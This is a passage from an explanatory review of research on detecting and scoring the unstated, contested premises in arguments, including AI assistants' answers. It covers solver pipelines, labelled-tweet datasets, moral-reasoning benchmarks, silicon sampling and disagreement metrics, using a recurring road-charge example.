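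4. The pipeline compares the parts of the claim with the parts of the premises and merges those that are close enough in meaning. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" have a similarity of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.6 in the example, so they become the same symbol. If a second model judges that two parts conflict, as with a tiger walking and a tiger sleeping, one becomes the negation of the other.
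5. A solver checks whether the premises could be true and the claim false. If not, the premises entail the claim.

Feng and Hunter tested this on the 2018 task and on a set of very short stories, where the missing premise explains how the beginning led to the ending. In one story, Jane teaches piano and spends the morning reading over coffee, and the missing link is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the share of 250 claims that the solver found to follow when they should:

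| Premises added | Short stories | 2018 task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The dataset's own premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated step | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated steps | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated steps | 0.716 | 0.560 |

The scores rise with each step, but it's not obvious what they measure. On the 2018 task, adding the warrant that people wrote and checked improved the score by less than two percentage points, while adding one sentence from DeepSeek improved it by twenty. Perhaps the human warrants still leave a gap. DeepSeek, which was given the claim, may also have used wording closer to it. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so the solver mostly tests whether every part of the claim has a near match in the premises, and longer chains contain more phrases that could match. Even with no added premise, the solver found that half of the story endings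 followed from the beginnings, which suggests that the merging is rather loose.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The unhelpful chains were just as long, and the pipeline's F1 for recognising them stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on both datasets. On the 2018 task, its F1 for recognising helpful chains rose from 0.45 with one step to 0.58 with three. Feng and Hunter tested only how well the pipeline classifies fixed candidates, and left free generation of premises for future work.

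In August, Feng and Hunter published a second version, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), which uses a harder set of texts. In a major change, the model's input now includes whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim, and the model writes the steps to fit. The texts come from the Microtext corpus, a collection of 112 short argumentative texts in which experts have marked which parts support or attack others. Feng and Hunter tested whether the solver could recover the relation in 420 pairs of statements. The pairs were divided equally between support, contradiction and no relation, so guessing would score about 0.33.

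The pipeline's best accuracy was about 0.43 without added premises and about 0.51 with one. The model also wrote chains of six steps, which were fed to the solver one step at a time. The sixth step was always discarded because it often just repeated the claim. Accuracy peaked at 0.555 with four steps and fell slightly with five.

These scores show whether a model can write an unstated premise linking two statements once it is told where that premise belongs. They don't show whether the writer had that premise in mind, or whether the pipeline could work out how two statements are related in a text that no expert has marked. A model that is told a stated premise contradicts a claim will try to produce a reason why it does.

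One of their examples starts from the premise that landfills produce a lot of odor and ends with the claim that they are a bad way to handle trash. The single added premise is that odor is a negative environmental impact, which is close to what the writer probably meant. The longer chain goes from odor to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management. It gives the solver more premises to use, but it also attributes a public health argument to a writer who didn't make one and may only have been complaining about the smell. They discard the sixth step, which states the verdict that inadequate management makes landfills "a bad solution".

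### Rebuilding whole arguments

AI answers usually run to several paragraphs and give many reasons that depend on one another. Ryu and colleagues built GAAR for texts of this length. The system takes an argument of a few sentences to a few paragraphs and produces a numbered list of premises, stated and unstated, with a conclusion that follows from them.

A language model first looks for fallacies, because an argument with a formal error should stay invalid when it is written out. The model then drafts the reconstruction using a guide to types of argument. One version of the guide has four general types and another has sixty of Walton's schemes. Next, the model translates the draft into logic, and a solver checks that the conclusion follows and removes any premise that no proof uses. The model then translates the result back into English. Finally, an LLM judge (a language model that grades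 another model's output) checks whether the reconstruction is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the draft fails a check, the system tries again with feedback.

Ryu and colleagues print one run in full, on a short argument for allowing abortion. The argument is that we allow contraception, abortion is in effect no different because both prevent the development of a potential human being, and so we should allow abortion too. GAAR's first draft supplied the principle that when two practices both stop a potential human being from developing, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge rejected this as too general because it would also apply to abstinence and celibacy.

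That is an odd objection, since nearly everyone thinks abstinence should be allowed. Forced sterilisation would have been a better counterexample, because it also prevents potential human beings from developing and the principle would permit it. The second draft narrowed the premise to the two practices in the text: if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. The judge accepted this version.

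The accepted premise, which is the narrower one, is more faithful to the text but less informative, because it does little more than restate the argument as a conditional. Someone who rejects the general principle can explain why and test it on other cases. GAAR's guide recommends adding only the bare conditional to arguments that aren't deductive.

All of GAAR's reconstructions were valid in the test, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.2 when the researchers just asked these models for a reconstruction. But GAAR keeps trying until the solver confirms that the argument is valid, and adding the bare conditional always makes it valid. GAAR's reconstructions were barely more faithful to the original text than GPT-5.2's, which won 48.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these comparisons and was also the model used to run GAAR. A human expert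 agreed with about 89% of its judgments in a sample.

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to create a dataset called Arguinas. People wrote about 43% of the arguments, for debating handbooks, newspaper columns and a website of pros and cons. Models, mainly GPT-5 and its successors, wrote most of the rest. On average, a reconstruction has about eight premises, and 41% of them are implicit.

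The share is 38% for arguments by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, somewhat lower than the 42% to 52% for most of the human sources. Ryu and colleagues conclude that models argue more directly than people do, but length could explain much of the difference. The handbook entries with the highest share average only 84 words, while the models' arguments average 333. Newspaper columns are about as long as the models' arguments, and their share is 42%, only four points higher.

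The 41% also depends on the system that did the counting, because GAAR adds a connecting premise wherever the solver needs one, and each of these counts as implicit. One of the reconstructed arguments opposes a ban on animal testing because the tests have led to medical breakthroughs. GAAR adds two premises to it. The first is that if the tests have produced breakthroughs that nothing else could have, and animals share our basic biology, then testing saves human lives. The second is that if testing saves human lives, we should not ban it. Both count equally towards the 41%, although hardly anyone would dispute the first and the debate is about the second.

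### Marking what kind of gap it is

Some programs only report that something is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk's labelled tweets serve this purpose, for example. According to *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), most attempts to detect unstated content have relied on outside knowledge, such as databases of common sense, and few have used the structure of the text. The main exception is Nancy Green's 2010 study of letters from genetic counsellors. Green mapped how the parts of each letter relate to one another, marking concessions, contrasts and evidence, and described the places where the writers could leave out part of an argument. Another way to use the text is to look for words like "because", but one researcher found that such markers mislead a system as often as they guide it.

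Sviridova, Cabrio and Villata (2026), in *Is There Anything More Deceptive than an Obvious Fact?*, sort implicit content into implicature, ambiguity and presupposition. Implicature usually means something a speaker conveys without saying it, ambiguity means wording with more than one possible meaning, and presupposition means something a sentence treats as already accepted. An assistant's advice on traffic could contain all three. "The charge would cut average commuting time" suggests that the cut is big enough to matter. "Average commuting time" could mean the average for drivers or for everyone who travels to work. "The city should stop subsidising drivers" presupposes that the city subsidises them now.

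The distinction matters because each kind calls for a different response. A reader can ask what an ambiguous phrase means, but she has to notice a presupposition before she can challenge it, and nothing in the sentence prompts her to notice it.

Sviridova and colleagues labelled 78 full discussions from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They also labelled the 112 Microtexts to see how text length and complexity affect the task. They then tested several models, including large language models, on detecting arguments with missing parts and identifying the type of implicit content. They conclude that implicit reasoning in long, unstructured discussions remains difficult for these models. Many conversations with an AI assistant are closer to the forum discussions than to the Microtexts, because earlier messages determine what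 later ones can leave out.

### The road charge again

None of these studies tested the road-charge argument, but their designs suggest what each method would do with it.

The 2018 task needs two candidate premises, only one of which supports the claim. Someone could write "residents care more about their time than about the charge" and its opposite, and any current model would choose correctly. The useful choice is between the average-benefit premise and the fairness premise. Both support the charge once the facts are in place, so the final check in Habernal and colleagues' procedure, which keeps only items where just one warrant fits the claim, would have rejected this pair.

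Two models could debate that pair, but Ku and colleagues' set-up rewards them for agreeing, and neither answer is the correct one. The transcript might be more useful than the verdict, because a copy defending the fairness premise would have to bring up people who lose from the charge, such as the commuter on two buses. Assigning sides hurt accuracy on the 2018 task, but it could help if the aim is to bring out objections.

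Feng and Hunter's pipeline would write the linking premises itself. A plausible chain is "Shorter commutes save residents time. Saved time benefits residents. Cities should benefit residents." The solver might well accept it, and few people would object to any of the three sentences. But "residents" could mean all residents, most of them or the average one, and the dispute is about which of these should count. Given the claim that the forecast counts against the charge, the August version could write an equally plausible chain about drivers who can't afford to pay.

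GAAR would probably try the sweeping premise first, reject it as too general, and then produce something like "if the charge would cut average commuting time, the city should charge drivers". This doesn't help with a single sentence, but it could be quite useful for a 300-word answer with nine premises, three or four of them implicit. An analyst could search the list for conditionals that begin with a fact and end with a "should" to find which steps depend on a value judgment that the assistant left out, though she would still have to work out what the judgment was.

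## How can anyone tell whether a reconstruction is right?

To score a reconstruction, researchers need a correct answer to compare it with. The text doesn't contain one because the author left the premise out, so researchers ask people what is missing, and those people often disagree. One person might read the road-charge argument and write the average-benefit premise, while another writes the fairness premise. A program that proposes the fairness premise would then be marked right or wrong depending on whose answer the researchers use.

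Few researchers have measured how large this disagreement is. Pastor and Oostdijk compared their labelled tweets with six earlier datasets of implicit arguments. None of the six includes a measure of how much people agreed, beyond chance, on the missing content. Some include a measure of agreement on an easier question, such as which side of a debate a comment takes. In one dataset, people freely wrote premises to link two claims, and the word overlap between different people's answers was only 32%.

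### Labelling the tweets

Pastor and Oostdijk wanted rules that would stop people inventing premises but still allow honest disagreement. A labeller decides whether each of the 1,482 tweets is missing a premise, a conclusion, or neither. If something is missing, the labeller splits the tweet into premises and a conclusion and writes out the missing part. The labeller must also name the argumentation scheme or state it as an if-then sentence, and the completed premises must entail the conclusion.

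The bare conditional would always satisfy the entailment rule, so Pastor and Oostdijk use the rule only to check that no step is left unstated. They rely on the scheme to limit what a labeller may add.

The missing part must also take a stance on covid or immigration. If it is neutral, the correct label is "none", even if the gap is large. This makes the dataset unusually relevant to contested premises. However, the researchers decided which stances count as controversial without asking the public, and gave the labellers examples.

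The rules seem to have helped. In a pilot with three student volunteers, alpha for agreement on whether anything was missing was 0.018 on the first 36 tweets, almost exactly chance level. It rose to 0.454 by the third set, after the researchers required a written breakdown of each argument and narrowed the range of topics. It fell to 0.310 in the fourth set, partly because one volunteer's work got worse in streaks.

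Five people labelled the full dataset over four months, and each tweet received at least three independent labels. The researchers had estimated a pace of 7.5 tweets an hour, and most labellers found doing more than two hours a day excruciating. On the 1,296 tweets that three people labelled, agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme had an alpha of 0.516. Alpha was 0.453 when the labels also distinguished missing premises from missing conclusions.

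These averages cover batches of tweets whose three-way alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the difference to who did the labelling. The same three people labelled the two batches with the highest agreement, and one person who often disagreed with the others worked on both of the batches with the lowest. The same pattern appeared on 186 tweets that all five people labelled, so the content of the batches can't be the main cause. A different choice of three labellers could therefore have made the task look much more or much less reliable. High agreement also doesn't show that the labellers were right, since they may just have had similar habits.

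### One tweet, three readings

One tweet accuses unnamed people of being "caught using false data" to recommend covid vaccines for children. It calls this an outrage and adds that they now want no studies done, that something needs to be done, and that it is all about "socialist control". Three labellers, who took the target to be the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the authorities in general, completed the argument differently:

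- Labeller A1 took the conclusion to be that this is an outrage and something must be done. The missing premise was that if the CDC is caught using false data to recommend the vaccine for children, this is an outrage and something must be done.
- Labeller A2 took the conclusion to be that it is all about socialist control. The missing premise was that pushing childhood vaccines with manipulated data, while suppressing scientific scrutiny, serves a control agenda and not public health.
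- Labeller A3 took the conclusion to be that this is an outrage, and found nothing missing.

A1's premise is close to the bare conditional, and hardly anyone would reject it, but A2's is a political accusation that many people would reject. Whether this tweet depends on a contested premise therefore depends on which labeller we believe. The two still count as agreeing, because both gave a label that counts as an enthymeme. Agreement on the premises must be lower than agreement on the labels, and Pastor and Oostdijk give no figure for it.

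They think some of the disagreement comes from overload, because a tweet with this many claims is hard to take apart, and that the rest is genuine. Another tweet mocks a politician for offering people a choice between taking the vaccine and losing the freedom to travel. One labeller supplied the conclusion that there is no real choice, relying on the commonsense premise that a choice requires two viable options. The other two found no enthymeme, and background reading would not settle which of them was right.

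Two more people then checked the labels. These validators could pick the existing answer they found soundest or write their own, and they agreed with the labellers more often than the labellers agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this as evidence that the majority was right, because the validators had already seen the answers. The same caution applies when an expert reads a program's premise and approves it. The evidence would be much stronger if the expert had written the same premise without seeing the program's answer.

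### Training on the disagreement

A program that learns from these tweets needs a target for each one. The usual target is the majority label, which is the same for a narrow vote as for a unanimous one. Pastor and Oostdijk also tried a target that keeps the spread of opinion, a probability estimated from the individual labels and adjusted for each labeller's habits. A tweet that divided the labellers might then have a target of 0.6 instead of 1.

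Pastor and Oostdijk trained the same small language model, DeBERTa, once with majority labels and once with the probabilities. Recall, the share of enthymemes the model caught, was 0.608 with majority labels and 0.706 with the probabilities. The test set contained only about 50 enthymemes, so the gain is roughly five tweets. The two versions also used different formulas for penalising errors during training. Pastor and Oostdijk call the results preliminary and say they don't show how much the disagreement itself contributed.

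Their October follow-up, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, makes the gain look even less secure. This time the version trained on majority labels had the higher recall, 0.898 against 0.706, but it wrongly flagged about half the tweets without an enthymeme. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off for a "yes", the two kinds of training gave indistinguishable F1 scores.

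Nothing else they tried raised F1 much either. All the DeBERTa versions scored between 0.65 and 0.69 once the cut-offs were set properly, and training on 1,334 tweets was hardly better than training on 300. Pastor and Oostdijk suspect that the task itself limits the score, because the votes were split on 37% of the tweets. For most tweets, two of the five votes came from validators who had seen the earlier answers, so five independent readers would probably have split more often.

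They propose comparing a program's output with all five people's votes. One of their models predicts how many of the five would find an enthymeme. Its F1 was about the same as before (0.675 against 0.671), but it predicted the exact split for 23.8% of tweets, up from 14.6%. For advice about a road charge, "about three readers in five would see a gap here" might be more useful than a yes or no.

The classifiers seem to respond more to the form of an argument than to its missing content. They tended towards "yes" for tweets that state a judgment and give an explicit reason, even when all labellers agreed that nothing was missing. Their predictions were uncertain for tweets that put two claims side by side and leave the reader to connect them. For 81% of the tweets with at least four votes for an enthymeme, no model gave a confident "yes". AI answers usually spell out their reasons with words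 like "because" and "therefore", so a classifier trained on these tweets might well flag them whether or not a contested premise is missing.

### Moral arguments from an encyclopedia

Experts have already written out many of the arguments in moral philosophy, but Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that no shared dataset records what each moral theory implies and how its principles apply. Each research team makes its own answers to score against, so a model can do well on one team's version of a theory and badly on another's.

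In July, the same team published a small test in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026). A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and wrote out their premises and conclusions. About two-thirds passed human review. The model being tested sees the passage and either the premises or the conclusion, and has to recover whichever is missing. An LLM judge then compares its answers with the official ones.

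Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them scored higher on recovering premises than on recovering conclusions, by 0.08 on average. To find out why the scores were so low, Kierans and colleagues read the chain of thought of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. It lost points for how it presented its answers, not because it refused to discuss moral theories it might object to.

Models often listed several conclusions when the official answer had only one, which lowered the share of their proposals that were correct. They also split compound claims. For example, one official conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. A model that lists one claim about deception and another about breaking promises can score zero, although the two claims together make up the official conclusion.

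The researchers then ran three experiments on five models. In the experiment on output format, the biggest improvement came from telling the models how many premises to give:

| Model | Asked for all premises | Told the number | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

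Asking for only the single most likely conclusion was riskier. It helped GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.200.

Another experiment removed the passage from the questions about conclusions. This barely lowered the scores and often raised them, by 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini. The third experiment added a paragraph explaining what counts as an argument. When the question also named the moral theory, the explanation raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11.

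Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under its best conditions. Kierans and colleagues chose those conditions after seeing the results, so these scores are an optimistic upper limit. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. No people have taken the test, so nobody knows whether 0.58 is a good score.

The experiments are strong evidence that the original scores underrated the models. But they also show that the test has little to do with unstated premises, because the premises are largely stated in the passage and the instructions ask for premises based directly on the text. The arguments are also famous enough for models to know them without the passage. In real use, nobody could tell a model how many premises an AI answer leaves out, because the model has to work that out too.

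A few of the official premises do go beyond the text. The argument about deception starts from the badness of false beliefs and concludes that people ought not to lie without a good reason. The official answer connects the two with a general premise that acts that cause intrinsically bad states of affairs are wrong unless something overrides this. An analyst of AI advice would look for this kind of step. If Kierans and colleagues scored such premises separately, even this small benchmark would provide some evidence of how well they can be found.

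### Can a language model mark the answers?

Two people can express the same premise in different words, so a computer can't mark reconstructions by looking for identical sentences. Kierans and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because its marks matched a human's best on a sample of answers. Its kappa with that person was about 0.52. If the judge and the human each accepted half of the sentence pairs as matches, that kappa would mean they disagreed on about one pair in four.

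Ryu and colleagues had more success using the same model as a judge. Their expert agreed with it 89% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.78 if the choices were evenly balanced. However, the model only had to choose the more faithful of two reconstructions, which may be easier than deciding whether two sentences express the same premise. Each team also compared its judge with only one person, and people disagree with each other.

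Kierans and colleagues chose their judge using answers from only two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. They warn that the judge may be unfair to models that phrase things differently, although they have no direct evidence of this. The official arguments carry a similar risk because one model generated all of them. The reviewer could remove bad arguments but didn't add readings the model had missed.

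A solver is more reliable than an LLM judge, but it can't check whether a reconstruction is faithful to the original text. *ReviewScore* (2025), a study of mistaken comments in scientific peer review, used a solver to check validity (whether the premises entailed the conclusion) and human annotators to check faithfulness (whether the reconstruction was true to the comment). For the road charge, all four candidate premises would pass a solver's check, given the right supporting facts. A careless LLM judge could also confuse the sweeping premise with the average-benefit premise, as an automatic similarity score might.

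### Noticing what matters in a case

A model can also miss an unstated premise because it never notices the fact that makes the premise matter. If it overlooks the commuter who loses forty minutes a day, it won't notice that the argument treats her loss as acceptable. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. They found that nearly all of them use short cases in which almost every detail is morally relevant, so the model doesn't have to pick out the facts that matter. By their count, only one paper gave models unfiltered information.

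*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which all three reviewers also worked on, reports an experiment that measures the difference this makes. Six models and a group of lay people read twelve moral cases from published research, identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighted those features, and gave an overall judgment. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features.

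For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new cases without morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models did significantly worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features, and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the lay answer in a comparison. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people.

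The result may not hold for current models, since all six models tested are now old. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first response. The judges didn't agree much either. On average, about 73% preferred the more popular answer, but with so few judges per pair, coin flips would have produced a little over 60%. Even so, the drop between the two experiments is a good reason to distrust tests that use tidy cases.

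Kierans and colleagues point out in their position paper that a test usually covers only the features its designers thought of. If nobody on the team thinks about disabled drivers, a program that finds a premise about them will get no credit for it.

Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. Yet 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed compare models with a reference answer, and only ten check whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range. The reviewers recommend breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing models with human experts at each step. They found no paper that checked whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

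### What an adequate test would need

A good test of reconstruction would accept more than one answer and show how well people do on the same task. The same data can serve both purposes. Suppose ten people read an assistant's answer about the road charge and independently write down the missing premise. Five write something like the average-benefit premise, three something like the fairness premise, and two say that nothing is missing.

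We can score each person by the share of the other nine who gave the same answer. The five who gave the average-benefit premise score 4/9, the three who gave the fairness premise score 2/9, and the other two score 1/9, so the average is 0.31. A program that proposes the average-benefit premise agrees with five of the ten people and scores 0.5, which is above that average. A program that proposes the fairness premise scores 0.3, which is about average. If the average-benefit premise were the only accepted answer, the second program would have failed.

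This requires more information about each text than most datasets contain. In their October paper, Pastor and Oostdijk call for more labellers per tweet, and for each labeller's own version of the missing part, because more tweets of the same kind are unlikely to help. Who the labellers are matters as much as how many there are. The group should include some people who oppose the charge, such as the resident who wants free roads, because people easily overlook a premise they already accept. After everyone has written an answer, the same people could rate all the premises, including the program's, without knowing which are the program's. This could catch good readings that nobody else thought of.

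The texts should be answers that AI systems actually gave, together with the user's question and any earlier messages. Tweets are a poor substitute, since those in Pastor and Oostdijk's dataset average only about 29 words. Ryu and colleagues' dataset has plenty of arguments by GPT-5 and its successors, but a program wrote the reconstructions, so they can't serve as independent correct answers. The texts should also be new, so that models can't have seen them in training. Some should contain no contested premise, so that a program that reports one in every answer will sometimes be wrong.

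## When is a premise contested?

A premise in an AI's argument deserves attention when it is unstated, disputed and decisive. A premise is decisive if the conclusion loses much of its support without it. Each of these three properties can occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

The road-charge argument leaves out the premise that residents would rather spend less time travelling. The argument fails without this premise, but hardly anyone disputes it. If the assistant also presupposed that the city subsidises drivers, many drivers would deny it. That presupposition wouldn't be decisive, though, because they could still accept the charge on the grounds that it shortens commutes. The average-benefit premise is unstated, disputed and decisive.

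An analyst can often tell from the text that a premise is unstated, but learning whether people dispute it requires asking them or finding a substitute for asking.

### Asking people

The most direct way to tell whether a premise is contested is to write it as a sentence and ask a sample of people whether they accept it. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used such ratings for 4,407 short statements. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. For "experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 raters agreed and 21 expected most people to agree. Only 12 of 21 agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

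Asking people whether they expect others to accept a premise is useful when the premise is unstated. A writer can safely omit a premise that readers accept and expect others to accept. Omitting a premise is risky when most people think everybody shares it but many don't.

Small samples make such results unreliable. With 21 raters, the margin of error on 57% agreement is about 21 percentage points in either direction. Answers also depend on how the premise is worded. Someone may agree that a city should do what benefits its residents on average, then change her mind when she hears about a commuter who loses forty minutes a day.

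Existing value surveys have larger and better samples. The World Values Survey, for example, has covered more than 120 societies since 1981. But its questions seldom match the premise of a particular argument. Respondents are asked whether avoiding a fare on public transport is justifiable, and their answers reveal little about whether they think a city may lengthen one person's commute to shorten nine others. An analyst who uses the nearest available question has to assume that people would answer both questions the same way.

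### Disagreement among labellers

Researchers who already pay people to label texts can look at where the labels differ. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that distinguishes two opposed camps from general uncertainty. It uses the shares of raters who choose the low end, the middle and the high end of a scale:

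opposition = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Suppose ten people rate the average-benefit premise. Four reject it, four accept it and two choose the middle, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. If all ten chose the middle, the average rating would be the same but the index would be 0.

Zhang and Çöltekin tested the index on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language, which are quite different from premises. They also trained programs to predict the index from the text alone. The programs often predicted low values for the most divisive items, which an analyst would most want to find.

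Labellers can also disagree about what a text means while sharing the same values. Pastor and Oostdijk's labellers had low agreement on whether a tweet left something out, but they might all have accepted the missing premise. Pastor and Oostdijk count content as controversial if it could influence or manipulate opinion, perceptions or behaviour on covid and immigration. A premise could do that even if everyone accepted it.

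Another shortcut is to rate how controversial the topic is. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) describes a program that learned to do this from Wikipedia entries. On a test set of social media posts, it ranked a controversial post above an uncontroversial one about 90% of the time. But a topic is broader than a premise. An answer about commuting times could get a low score whatever value judgment it relied on, and an answer about feminism could get a high score even if all its premises were widely accepted.

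### Asking a model instead

A language model can guess what the public thinks in seconds. In silicon sampling, researchers give a model the profile of a person, such as their age, job and religion, and have it answer survey questions as that person would. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey. The model answered 30 times for each profile. Some of the questions asked whether a practice is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The table shows results from the version that asked the questions in separate batches, with standard deviation as the measure of spread:

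| Practice | People: average | People: spread | GPT-5.4: average | GPT-5.4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 2.99 | 5.39 | 0.64 |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 2.70 | 3.80 | 1.09 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 2.99 | 5.05 | 2.08 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model's average answer on the death penalty is fairly close to the real one. But anyone who relied on its answers would think Singaporeans largely agree on this question, when it is one of those that divide them most. Across all the questions on morals and immigration, the simulated answers had only 24% of the real spread. On seven of the 19 moral questions, every simulated person gave the same answer.

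This problem also appears outside Singapore and in other models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) says that research on simulated respondents consistently finds too little variance. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how long police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. The models' answers varied less than people's and tended to favour governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated participants, though Patel and colleagues call these findings initial.

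Analysts could instead put the same question to several models and look for disagreement. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They scored how strongly each of twelve models favoured each value, and found substantial disagreement on over 70,000 of the requests.

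These disagreements are better evidence about companies' instructions than about public opinion. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five failed to follow the company's published rules in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Three AI judges assessed compliance and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.42). Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace many of the failures to rules that conflict or are open to interpretation.

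Agreement among models is poor evidence that a premise is uncontested, because models can also agree on questions that divide people. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models sided with Greece in its dispute with Turkey over islands in the Aegean. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, because models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models matched human judgments in clear moral cases but differed systematically from them in cases that divide people.

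### An AI-written demonstration from Estonia

*Naturalizing Economic Common Sense in Estonian Public-Service Opinion Discourse* (Karjus, 2026) is an AI-generated demonstration, not a real study. According to a note on its first page, Karjus used AI agents to produce it in about an hour for a seminar at the University of Tartu. It describes a search for contestable economic assumptions that opinion articles from ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, present as already accepted. Its percentages shouldn't be cited as findings, but its coding scheme shows what a real study of this kind would measure.

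In the scheme, GPT-5.4 labels one sentence at a time. It checks for wording that treats a problem or change as given, wording that suggests a recurring pattern, and rhetorical questions. It also checks whether the sentence treats a contestable economic assumption as accepted. If so, it writes out the assumption and records whether the article endorses it. For instance, the invented sentence "How much longer can the city afford free roads?" assumes that free roads are becoming unaffordable.

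No experts labelled a set of sentences for comparison, so nobody knows how accurate the labels are. The same model identifies both the wording and the assumption, so any link between them may only reflect the model's tendencies. The most serious limitation for finding contested premises is that nobody asks readers whether they reject the assumptions. Instead, GPT-5.4 classifies them as contestable or not, and the Singapore results suggest that it could miss many. The scheme also doesn't test whether an article's conclusion depends on the assumption. *Ideological Presuppositions in Media Coverage of Corporation Tax Policy* (Graham and O'Rourke, 2024) studies similar material in the British and Irish media.

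### An illustrative score

A simple score can combine dispute and decisiveness. The score below is an illustration, not a published metric, and its survey figures are invented.

If a share *a* of people accept a premise, two people chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2a(1 − a). This is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a measure of dispute from 0 to 1:

dispute = 4a(1 − a)

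Dispute is 0.19 if 95% of people accept the premise and 0.99 if 55% do. To measure how decisive the premise is, we could ask one random group to suppose that it is true and another to suppose that it is false. The difference in their support for the road charge is the fall in acceptance when people deny the premise. Multiplying dispute by this fall gives the score:

| Premise | Accept it | Dispute | Support for the charge if true | Support if false | Fall | Score |
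|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents would rather spend less time travelling | 95% | 0.19 | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Average-benefit premise | 55% | 0.99 | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The premise about travel time is more decisive, but the average-benefit premise scores about four times as high because far more people dispute it. A premise that divided people evenly but did not affect their support for the charge would score 0.

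An experiment gives some idea of how decisive the commuting forecast is. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed people in and around New York before and after the city began charging drivers in January 2025. Telling opponents that the charge had reduced driving times raised their support by 9 percentage points. So the forecast matters, but many opponents were not persuaded. A similar experiment on the average-benefit premise would be harder, because no measurement shows a value judgment to be true.

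The formula gives a premise that 5% of people accept the same dispute score as one that 95% accept. The sweeping premise would therefore look safe because almost everyone rejects it. In such cases, the share of people who reject the premise is a better warning.

The overall figure can also hide a division between groups. Suppose half the city's residents drive and half take the bus, and 20% of drivers and 90% of bus passengers accept the average-benefit premise. Overall acceptance is 55%, so dispute is 0.99, the same as if both groups were at 55%. But dispute is 0.64 among drivers and 0.36 among bus passengers, an average of 0.50, so about half of the overall disagreement is between the two groups.

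### Whose disagreement counts?

A small group's objections can barely affect the score, even when its members lose the most. Suppose the 2% of residents who would lose most, because they would have to give up their cars and take two buses, all reject the average-benefit premise, while 97% of everyone else accepts it. Overall acceptance is still about 95%, so the premise looks settled. A survey of residents would also leave out people who drive in from other towns and would have to pay the charge.

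It seems better to report acceptance of a premise separately for the groups that would gain or lose most. Analysts should choose these groups before they see the answers, because if they checked enough groups, they could find one that rejects the premise in almost any case.

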